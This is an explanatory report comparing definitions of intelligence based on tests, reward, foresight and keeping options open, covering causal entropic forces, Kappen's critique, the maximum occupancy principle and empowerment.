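# Defining intelligence by foresight and by keeping options open, compared with test-based and computational definitions

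## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is the general name for abilities such as learning, reasoning, planning and solving unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested for it in people since Alfred Binet's first scale of 1905, and biologists and computer scientists use the word for animals and machines, but no definition has become standard. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Many overlap, but a few conflict. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon included knowledge a person already has, while H. Woodrow included only the capacity to acquire new capacities, so their definitions could rank a well-read adult and a quick child differently. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

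Most of these definitions concern what someone can learn or achieve. Some researchers have instead proposed that intelligence is the tendency to keep many possible futures open, or the ability to foresee the future and influence it.

A chess master would come top in a chess test. A crow that pushes a stick into a hole to get at a grub could not take that test, but it has solved a practical problem with a tool. A person who has just inherited a fortune may have solved nothing, but can travel, study, invest or stay at home, and so has more options than the master or the crow. Even within chess, doing well on the test does not guarantee general ability. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of the game, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless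 until people reworked it.

### Agents, rewards and information

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person or a program. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, and the agent may observe only part of it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A reward is a number, received along with the observations, that indicates how good the agent's present situation is.

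Legg and Hutter illustrate these terms with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess one every round. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may pay better, and a good player would notice this after some rounds and switch.

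A time horizon is how far into the future an agent looks or a measure extends. Many formal models gradually give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts for 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away counts for roughly 0.004. Legg and Hutter put the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is 20 steps in this example.

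The choice of time horizon can reverse the ranking of two agents. In one of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and stays ahead after that.

This report also uses two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits (natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits.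 For an action A and a later outcome X, it is H(X) − H(X|A), the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy that remains once the action is known.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then a fair coin lands, unaffected by the choice. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which button the agent pressed does not reduce that entropy, so the mutual information between the choice and the outcome is 0, and the agent controls 0 bits of the outcome. Now suppose the left button turns the coin to heads and the right one turns it to tails, and the agent presses each half the time. The outcome still has 1 bit of entropy, but the agent's choice now determines it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these two cases. If the agent in the second case always presses the left button, entropy and mutual information both fall to 0, even though the agent could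 still produce tails by pressing the right one.

Foresight, by contrast, can help someone who has no control over what they are predicting. Players in the guessing game cannot influence how the coins fall, but those who have worked out the coins' bias win more money than those who have not.

### Definition, measure, drive and situation

Proposals about intelligence often conflate four things that need separate arguments. A definition states what intelligence is. A measure assigns a number to an agent by some procedure. A drive is a rule or tendency that produces behaviour. The fourth is a property of the situation an agent happens to be in.

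A definition can be clear and still be unusable as a measure. Legg and Hutter's formal definition contains a quantity that no program can compute, so nobody can apply it directly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a usable test based on it. The test samples short random programs to serve as environments, discards those that run for too long, and scores agents over trials of fixed length. None of these choices follows from the definition, so if the test ranked agents oddly, the fault could lie in either the choices or the definition.

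A measure can also come before any good definition. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of temperature. People began with the feeling that some things are hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury matched that feeling fairly well, that observers agreed with one another more when they read the column, and that it gave steady melting points. By the time a theory explained heat as the motion of molecules, the human sense of hot and cold, which had been the original standard, was only minor and unreliable evidence of temperature. A new measure of intelligence may therefore sometimes contradict ordinary judgement without being wrong. But it needs to agree with that judgement to some extent at first, and to justify departing from it by making other observations more regular.

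Defining intelligence by a drive calls for more caution. Hunger makes an animal forage, and it may forage cleverly, but the strength of its hunger doesn't measure its cleverness. Similarly, a rule such as "move towards states from which many futures remain reachable" might produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but it would take a further argument to show that intelligence consists in following such a rule, or that an agent which follows it more closely is more intelligent.

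A simple way to check whether a number measures the situation is to swap the agents, leave everything else in place, and see if the number stays the same. If a beginner takes over the master's seat in the middle of a game, the number of legal moves does not change. If the heir's money goes to a cousin, the cousin also gets most of the heir's options. The check is harder to apply to animals and robots, because an agent's body moves with it, and a strong arm or a sharp beak also opens up futures. Anyone measuring available futures has to decide whether the body belongs to the agent or to its situation, and the decision can change the score.

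### Ability and the disposition to use it

An ability is what an agent could do if it tried, and a disposition is what it tends to do. Psychologists who test intelligence usually want to measure the ability. Cyril Burt, one of those in Legg and Hutter's collection, wrote that in measuring it "we try to rule out" a child's zeal, interest and industry. Cronbach and Meehl describe a child with an IQ of 135 whose three teachers complain that the child is stupid. Unless there had been a testing error, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and look for what was holding the child back, perhaps personality or poor study habits. Hans Eysenck used letters for the distinction: intelligence A is the biological basis in the brain, B is what shows in everyday behaviour, which has many other influences, and C is performance on the tests.

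For machines, Legg and Hutter count only what an agent achieves when it actively pursues a goal. They grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" and have no wish to use its intelligence, but argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Under their definition, an agent that scores badly may lack the ability or may not be pursuing the reward. Experiments with animals have a similar ambiguity. Experimenters cannot explain the task to an animal, so they shape its behaviour with food, and a poor result may mean that the animal could not solve the problem or that it never learned what the problem was.

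A good choice can also turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". For the first twelve notes, "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Any sensible player then says "Yes" to the thirteenth, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say "No" and live, even though "Yes" was the better choice given what the player could have known. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward good choices on average, over many situations, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the choice was.

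Keeping options open seems at first to be a disposition rather than an ability, since a person who is able to do it can still deliberately marry, sign a mortgage or cut ties with someone. Similarly, a measure based on behaviour gives 0 bits to the agent that always presses the left button, while a measure based on what the agent could bring about gives it 1 bit.

### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem in the 1940s with the word "probability". His solution was to replace a vague concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. He thought we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes the four qualities he looked for, each a matter of degree: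 similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses these qualities to assess six definitions of intelligence (IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction) and recommends an extended version of the prediction definition.

Similarity requires that the new concept fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. The new concept can still differ greatly from the old one where that is useful, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is easy to measure but has nothing to do with intelligence.

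An exact definition can't rely on words as unclear as the one it defines. Many dictionary entries for intelligence do this by using words like "understand", which is no clearer than "intelligence". Chen adds that when a definition is used to compare people with machines, its terms should mean the same for both. "Memory" doesn't meet this condition, because an engineer can add more memory to a computer but not to a person.

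A concept is fruitful if it can be used to state laws and make predictions. Chen looks for two signs of this: the test is practical to run, and agents that do better on it also tend to do better in similar real situations. A concept can be measurable without being fruitful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact testing procedure, then dropped it after finding no laws that connected it with anything else. Simplicity is the least important criterion and is mainly used to choose between definitions that are otherwise equally good.

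The criteria can conflict. Speed at solving 1,000 equations is a simple and exact definition, but Chen rejects it as too far from what people mean by intelligence. Definitions that use entropy or mutual information tend to be exact almost automatically, but it is less certain that they meet the criteria of similarity and fruitfulness.

The criteria alone also don't determine which definition is best. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, had already used nearly the same four and favoured his own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", while Chen uses them and arrives at prediction. Legg and Hutter see no place for limited resources in a definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Carnap might not have minded the disagreement,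 since on the Encyclopedia's account several explications of one concept can coexist for different purposes, and none is the correct one.

That tolerance is open to an objection the philosopher Peter Strawson made against Carnap, that replacing a concept may simply change the subject. Carnap answered that many of the old problems came from unclear language and disappear when the language is made clear. Strawson's worry still seems fair for intelligence. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, warns that researchers who leave a key aspect out of a working definition can end up studying a different phenomenon without noticing. An exact theory of having many options might be a very good theory of power, or of freedom of action, without being about intelligence. Carnap himself found two separate concepts under the word "probability",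 the degree to which evidence supports a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and he held that no broader concept covered both. The word "intelligence" could also cover separate concepts that no broader one unites.

### Construct validity

Carnap's criteria apply to concepts. A test score also needs a check for what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for properties that no single outcome can represent. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To help decide between the two, they suppose that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing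 anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

The same reasoning gives a fairly demanding test for any score of how many futures an agent keeps open. If the score measures intelligence, it should rise with other signs of intelligence, such as learning new tasks quickly, and it should change little when the agent gets more money or a longer arm but is otherwise the same.

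Designers of AI tests often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from findings like these that many benchmarks are largely useless. This slightly overstates the findings, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers never checked. Its users would still have no good reason to rely on it, though.

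According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, researchers who use the statistical methods of human intelligence testing to extract general capabilities from many benchmark scores often get a proxy for model size. Larger models may well be more capable, but a score that mostly reflects size adds little to what researchers could learn by counting the model's parameters.

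## Causal entropic forces and the entropy of future paths

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer published *Causal Entropic Forces*, a short letter, in *Physical Review Letters* in 2013. They proposed that behaviour such as tool use and cooperation can arise in a simple physical system if a force pushes the system towards states from which many different futures are open. The letter contains a formula, four simulations and a fairly cautious suggestion about adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross later made much larger claims for the idea.

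### The formula

They started from the entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long, chain-like molecules have far more crumpled shapes than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists write this kind of force as F = T∇S. S is the entropy of the system's present condition, which is higher when more arrangements of the system's parts produce that condition. The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises. T is the temperature of the surroundings, which scales the force.

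Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the shape of this formula and changed what S counts. In their version it counts paths. A path x(t) is a complete record of the system's positions and momenta from the present, time 0, up to a time horizon τ. They group together all the paths that begin in the same present state X, and define the causal path entropy of that state as

S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

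Here Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system takes a particular path, given where it starts. The integral adds up the contributions of all possible paths, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which only converts the result into physical units. Apart from that constant, this is the ordinary formula for entropy, applied to whole paths instead of single outcomes. The entropy would be 3 bits if the system could take eight equally likely paths and 0 if it could take only one.

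The causal entropic force is then F(X, τ) = T∇S(X, τ). The gradient points from the present state towards neighbouring states with more varied futures. T is now a "causal path temperature", which sets how strongly the system favours such states and is not a physical temperature. T and τ are the only free parameters.

The force vanishes in three cases. When τ is 0, there is no future to count. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, every state has exactly one future, so all states have the same entropy. And if the dynamics are the same everywhere, as in endless empty space, moving the system does not change the entropy of its possible futures.

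Wissner-Gross and Freer supplied randomness with a simulated heat bath, which gives the forced parts of the system new random pushes at short intervals. They showed that the force is then an average of the possible first pushes, each weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. That diversity covers every moving part of the system, including parts the force does not act on. They suggest that an agent could estimate the force by simulating many random futures with a learned model of its world. Computing the force therefore requires predicting what would follow from each push.

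### Four simulations

The simplest simulation was of a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer reason that random wandering can take the most varied routes from there because it is the point farthest from the walls. Under diffusion alone, the particle's average position would have drifted towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

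In the next simulation, a pole hung down from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that from the upright position, the cart can swing the pole to any angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its rotation would be less varied.

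The tool use puzzle was based on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. Disc I stands for the animal and is too big to fit in a narrow tube. Disc III, the object of interest, sits inside the tube, and the smaller Disc II lies outside. Under the force, Disc I knocked Disc II into the tube, where it hit Disc III and released it. Disc I could then push Disc III directly.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had access to one handle of a string that ran around a bar. A third disc rested on the bar, out of reach. A separate causal entropic force acted on each of the first two discs. They lined up, pushed down on their handles together and brought the third disc within reach.

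The behaviour was not programmed in the sense that the discs had no instruction to retrieve anything, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did choose the situations. In the tool puzzle, Disc I can do little besides retrieval that could change its future much. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose the masses and drag so that pulling together produced a much larger force on the third disc than pulling separately. They also started the discs in uneven positions so that timing would matter. Interesting behaviour also depended on the two parameters. It arose when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies (for the pole, the energy needed to lift it) and when τ was longer than the system's own time scale (for the pole, the time it takes to swing through a semicircle).

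Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the two puzzles as the first standard tests of animal cognition that a simple physical process has completed. The comparison with animals is weaker than it sounds, because a crow facing a tube has to work out what the stick will do, which is a large part of what the experimenter wants to test. The causal entropic force is computed from the discs' equations of motion, which already specify the consequences of every push. A test that measures understanding in a crow may therefore lack construct validity when applied to a disc.

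### From adaptive behaviour to intelligence

The letter concludes that its results suggest a "potentially general" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross went further in a talk that November, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013). He presented F = T∇S as a statement of what intelligence is, a force that acts to maximise future freedom of action. He called it probably the closest thing to an E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen. In *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he told Inside Science, "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence."

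He developed the idea in essays for the website Edge. In *Intelligence As a Property* he argues that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property and study it as a process that maximises freedom over time. In *Engines Of Freedom* he calls wealth "arguably just a measure of freedom" and holds that destructive acts are highly unintelligent because they tend to be hard to reverse. But an heir's fortune is little evidence of the heir's skill at gaining freedom. Unless one already accepts the definition, whether an irreversible act is unintelligent presumably depends on what it achieves.

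In the talk, Wissner-Gross also compares pursuing a goal to travelling through a tunnel, or to putting money into an investment that cannot be sold for a while. In both cases a person gives up some options now to have more later. This explains why an agent that maximises its freedom would pursue some goals, but not why people pursue goals that leave them with less freedom in the long run.

His evidence for the broader claim was a video of Entropica, a program built on the same principle. The video shows the program playing the video game Pong against itself, keeping a simulated social network connected and sending ships through the Panama Canal. The narrator says that Entropica could "earn money trading stocks", but later explains that the stock was simulated and traded within a range, which makes buying low and selling high work well. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the letter,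 and still thought it was soberly presented after watching the video. But in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he found the video over the top, and asked whether Entropica had really made money or had just done passably in a simple simulation.

Ball was responding to the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected in the New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013) that unified, one-size-fits-all solutions of this kind almost never work. The equation ranks actions by the futures they lead to, but it fairly clearly lacks a way for an agent to find out which futures those are. Someone who wants to keep their options open in a foreign city, for example, needs to know about trains, money, the language and which streets are dangerous. Wissner-Gross and Freer leave this knowledge to "learned models", but the equation doesn't specify how an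 agent would learn them.

Davis attributed part of the disagreement to a difference between disciplines. Physicists, he said in a remark quoted by Ball, may like a parsimonious equation whose results look like elementary intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about parsimony. Ball defended the approach by saying that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule, which can be useful even if no real particle obeys it. That seems a good reason to publish the simulations, but it does not make the rule a definition of intelligence.

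In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) claims that he reported the main relations in 2004, in a simpler model of moving particles that form an elastic body. He puts the two sets of equations side by side, and they look alike. But his complaint is mostly about who reported the relations first, and it has little bearing on whether the force produces intelligent behaviour.

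### Kappen's objection

A more serious problem is that the force may be zero. Kappen (2018) argues in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* that the path entropy in the reported examples is the same from every starting state.

Suppose a walker on an endless line tosses a fair coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. After ten steps the walker has taken one of 1,024 equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 10 bits, 1 bit for each toss. It would be 10 bits from any other starting point.

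Kappen shows that the same holds for a large class of mechanical systems. Their next state depends only on their present state and fresh noise, so they are first-order Markov processes. For such a process, the entropy of the whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the states the system might have reached by then.

In these systems, each step is a predictable movement plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its width, not its centre. Gravity, springs and collisions affect only the predictable movement, so they shift the centre without changing the entropy. In one dimension, noise with a variance of 1 contributes ½ ln(2πe), or about 1.42 nats, at every step.

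If the noise is equally strong in every state, these one-step entropies don't depend on the state, and averaging over states makes no difference. Ten steps give about 14.2 nats wherever the system starts, so the entropy has no gradient and the force is zero.

A ball balanced on a hilltop and a ball at the bottom of a bowl have equal path entropies if the pushes on them are equally random, because each sequence of pushes produces its own path. This is surprising because small pushes send the first ball to very different places, while the second always rolls back to roughly the same spot, but path entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the paths end.

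Kappen's argument also casts doubt on the explanation of the tool puzzle. The heat bath pushes only the parts that the force acts on, in this case Disc I. Once Disc III is loose, its movements follow from those of the other discs, so it adds no randomness of its own. Releasing it should therefore not raise the path entropy.

Shrinking the time steps does not avoid the problem, because the path entropy diverges in continuous time. Kappen points out that a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of some reference system, would stay finite and could vary with the starting state. Its gradient might produce the reported force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference system, so he calls their description incomplete.

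Walls could produce a force. Suppose the walker stands right beside a wall, and any path that crosses the wall has a probability of zero. Over two steps, a walker far from the wall has four possible paths and 2 bits of path entropy. The walker at the wall has only the two paths that begin with a step away from it, and 1 bit of path entropy, whether or not one rescales the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Entropy now rises with distance from the wall, which produces a force towards open space.

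Kappen accepts that walls which absorb paths would have this effect, but adds that the reported behaviour would then come entirely from the interaction with the walls. He rejects the explanation because, on his reading, all the collisions in the letter are elastic. A particle that bounces follows a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall, so no entropy is lost. Wissner-Gross and Freer do state in their derivation that paths outside the allowed region have probability zero, but this is true of both kinds of wall and so doesn't settle the matter. Kappen's argument holds if particles bounce, since no path then gets outside, but the walls produce a force if the calculation discards the paths that would have left.

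If the walls alone explained the behavior of the particle in a box, that would be only a small problem for Wissner-Gross and Freer, who say they introduced a bounded region precisely to make some places different from others. The cart and pole is a more serious problem. They explain the swing-up by the angles and rotations the cart can easily reach, and boundaries play no part in that explanation. But with constant noise, being able to reach many angles easily doesn't raise the path entropy.

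Kappen also considers hidden variables. If an observer sees only part of a system, the visible part may not be a first-order Markov process, and the entropy may no longer divide into constant steps. He thinks this could explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the two simpler examples, and notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention needing hidden variables. Their letter gives the idea little support. Its general definition averages over unseen surroundings, but in the simulations those surroundings are a heat bath that delivers fresh noise at each interval. Wissner-Gross and Freer also include every part of the system in the path and write the path probability as a first-order Markov chain.

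Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply. The simulations may have worked because the program had to estimate path entropy from a limited sample of futures. An estimate based on how widely the sampled paths spread would favour the hilltop over the bowl, although the exact quantity does not. The behaviour would then be real, but the published formula would not explain it. An independent attempt to rebuild the particle in a box, which Ecosyste.ms lists as *Causal Entropic Forces*, did not reproduce the result reliably. This is weak evidence, because the new code may be at fault.

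### Flocks

Some later models avoid Kappen's result by counting futures differently. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, give every available future path the same probability. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, which can differ between states.

In Mann and Garnett's simplest example, eight agents each choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, and nobody knows which is which. If all five final options are equally likely for each agent, each has a 4 in 5 chance of choosing the door that leads to four. The chance that all eight choose the same door is then about 17%, compared with 0.8% if each had tossed a coin. Mann and Garnett conclude that groups can keep their future path entropy high by staying together.

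Mann and Garnett also derive a rule for individuals. When neither option can turn out to be a dead end, and A agents have chosen one option and B the other, the next agent picks the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). If three have gone left and one right, the next goes left with probability 2/3. This matches a form of Weber's law, a rule from psychology about how organisms respond to proportions. Mann and Garnett suggest that evolution has favoured social rules that tend to maximise entropy, and do not suppose that animals calculate it. They describe the principle as an assumption of maximum ignorance about what the agents will do, and admit that the principle offers no clear way to model groups whose members want different things.

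Charlesworth and Turner (2019) modelled moving animals more directly in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes their model as one in which each agent sees its neighbours through a simple retina, searches the tree of its possible moves and picks the move that leads to the most distinct future views. The agents stay together, align their directions and avoid collisions, although the model has no rules for these behaviours. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, Turner (2023) got aligned groups from agents that turn to maximise the entropy of their future paths over environmental states. The order broke down with enough noise in the agents' steering or in their predictions of where the others would go.

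Turner also mentions that animals might behave like this because an agent with access to more varied environments can choose among them to meet whatever need comes up. That is plausible, but flocking is weak evidence for it. Craig Reynolds had already produced realistic flocks in 1987 from a few local rules without look-ahead, so observing a flock doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

### The maximum occupancy principle

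The most developed successor replaces the force with an agent that chooses its own policy. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as possible, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. On this view, food and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

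They measure occupancy by entropy, and prove that nothing else meets a few conditions they find intuitive. Taking a rare path should add more occupancy than taking a common one, the measure should change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a two-step path should be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. The value of a state s under a policy π is then

V(s) = α H(A|s) + β Σ π(a|s) H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

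H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of the state that follows action a. The sums run over the possible actions and, in the last term, also over the possible next states s′, each reached with probability p. The weights α and β determine how much each kind of entropy counts, and γ is the discount factor. In most of the experiments α is 1 and β is 0, so only the entropy of the agent's actions counts.

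The equation is recursive because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that come after it. Suppose an agent always has two actions available, and neither limits its later choices. It does best to choose each with equal probability, which gives an entropy of ln 2 nats per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, V = ln 2 + 0.9V, so V = ln 2/0.1 = 6.93 nats, or 10 bits. In a dead end the only available action is to stay, so the entropy at every step is 0, and so is the value.

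Suppose the agent is at a junction where one action leads to this freedom and the other to the dead end. In a deterministic world with these weights, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(γV(s′)). This is e^6.24, or about 512, for freedom and 1 for the dead end, so the agent chooses freedom 512 times out of 513. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would choose freedom only two times out of three. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their framework implicitly contains a survival instinct. In this example, the strength of that instinct depends entirely on how much the agent discounts the future.

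They tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with a little food in one corner. The agents used one unit of energy per step and died when they ran out. A random walker died before it had visited much of the grid. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms and went straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one food source. Enough random moves had been added to its behavior to roughly match the occupancy agent's lifespan.

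In another grid, a simulated mouse had to get food while a cat chased it. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, then took the unguarded food. It circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. With plenty of energy, the occupancy mouse ran from the cat, but it risked being caught when it was close to starving.

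Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also used a cart and pole, where the run ended if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. This is almost the opposite of the 2013 simulation's result, even though both methods were meant to maximise the variety of future paths. A simulated four-legged robot trained with no reward learned to walk, jump and spin, and it travelled farther than one rewarded for staying alive.

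They describe another result as a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. The fence was open about half the time with β at 0 and almost always with β at 1, because a free pet made the next state less predictable. The pet moved at random, though, so the agent would presumably have done the same for anything else that did. A related test shows the problem with valuing noise. When actions in one room had random effects, agents with a higher β spent more time there, although agents that looked far enough ahead were less attracted to it.

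Kappen's theorem still applies to an occupancy agent, since the agent's path entropy is also a sum of one-step terms, but the terms are no longer equal. The agent can have nine actions in one state and only one in another, and its policy affects how often it reaches each state. If every state offered the same actions and none was a dead end, all states would have equal value and the agent would wander at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say much the same about open space. They also show that the preference for states with many actions disappears if one replaces entropy with relative entropy, measured against a default policy. Kappen had suggested relative entropy for continuous time.

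So the new principle avoids the objection, but the objection still applies to the 2013 simulations. The new principle also supports Kappen's remark about walls, because the interesting behaviour depends on states where the future ends. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that internal states such as energy and end states such as starvation are critical to their results. The designers chose where the future ends for the pole, deciding that a tilt of 37 degrees should count as death.

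In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) treats maximum occupancy, empowerment and related theories as different ways of maximising entropy under constraints. He links causal entropic forcing to a form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step. He also argues that occupancy agents seem to pursue goals because the modeller's division of the system into actions and states implicitly requires them to survive. If he is right, much of the apparent purpose in their behaviour comes from this constraint, while entropy explains its variety.

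The agents in the grids also knew their own state exactly and had the transition probabilities they needed to compute the best policy. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends the principle to agents that receive only noisy observations and have to form beliefs about what they cannot see. Their situation is closer to an animal's, and they again need the knowledge that the 2013 equation left to learned models.

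Occupancy has mixed results as a measure of intelligence. The best achievable value of a state depends on the world, the available actions and the discount factor. It is the same for any agent with the same body, so it measures the situation. The entropy that an agent's own policy achieves does depend on the agent, and scoring well takes some competence. The random walker, for example, varied its choices as much as possible at every step but starved. However, with β at 0, an agent that survives forever by always making its single best move scores 0, the same as a dead one. A chess program that always plays the strongest move it can find would also score 0, while one that picks legal moves at random would score well until it lost.

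## Empowerment, or how many futures an agent can choose between

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), eight years before Wissner-Gross and Freer published their letter. Empowerment is another way to count futures, but it includes only those that an agent can bring about by its own actions and then tell apart with its own senses.

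Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to stand in for the many specific ones that seem to guide living things. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and more of each means more options. In the board game Othello, players who keep many legal moves available tend to do better. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had already made a similar idea an ethical rule: always act to increase the number of choices. Their version is more cautious: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

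In *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and hadn't worked out how owning one would change their lives. Salge and colleagues think that people value being prepared and that empowerment can measure how prepared they are.

### Definition

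Suppose an agent may carry out any sequence of n actions, and picks the whole sequence in advance. Its empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ).

Aⁿ is the sequence of actions that starts at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors read after the last action, and I is the mutual information between them. The distribution p(aⁿ) is the probability that the agent picks each sequence. Engineers call the maximum of I over all choices of p(aⁿ) the capacity of a channel, meaning the most information a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the agent is both sender and receiver, because it sends with its actions and receives with its sensors.

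Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do. The agent from the opening section that always presses the left button therefore has an empowerment of 1 bit.

Empowerment includes only control whose effects the agent can perceive. If an agent can take a hundred different actions but perceives the same result after each one, its empowerment is 0. In a companion paper, also called *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

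### Counting cells

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one end state, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the end state. The mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the end state, which is largest when all reachable end states are equally likely. With N distinguishable end states, empowerment is log₂ N.

A robot stands on a floor of square cells. At each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. Over two steps it has 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell. Moving left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. On an open floor the robot can end in 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells (2.58 bits), and from the middle of a long corridor one cell wide it can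 reach 5 (2.32 bits).

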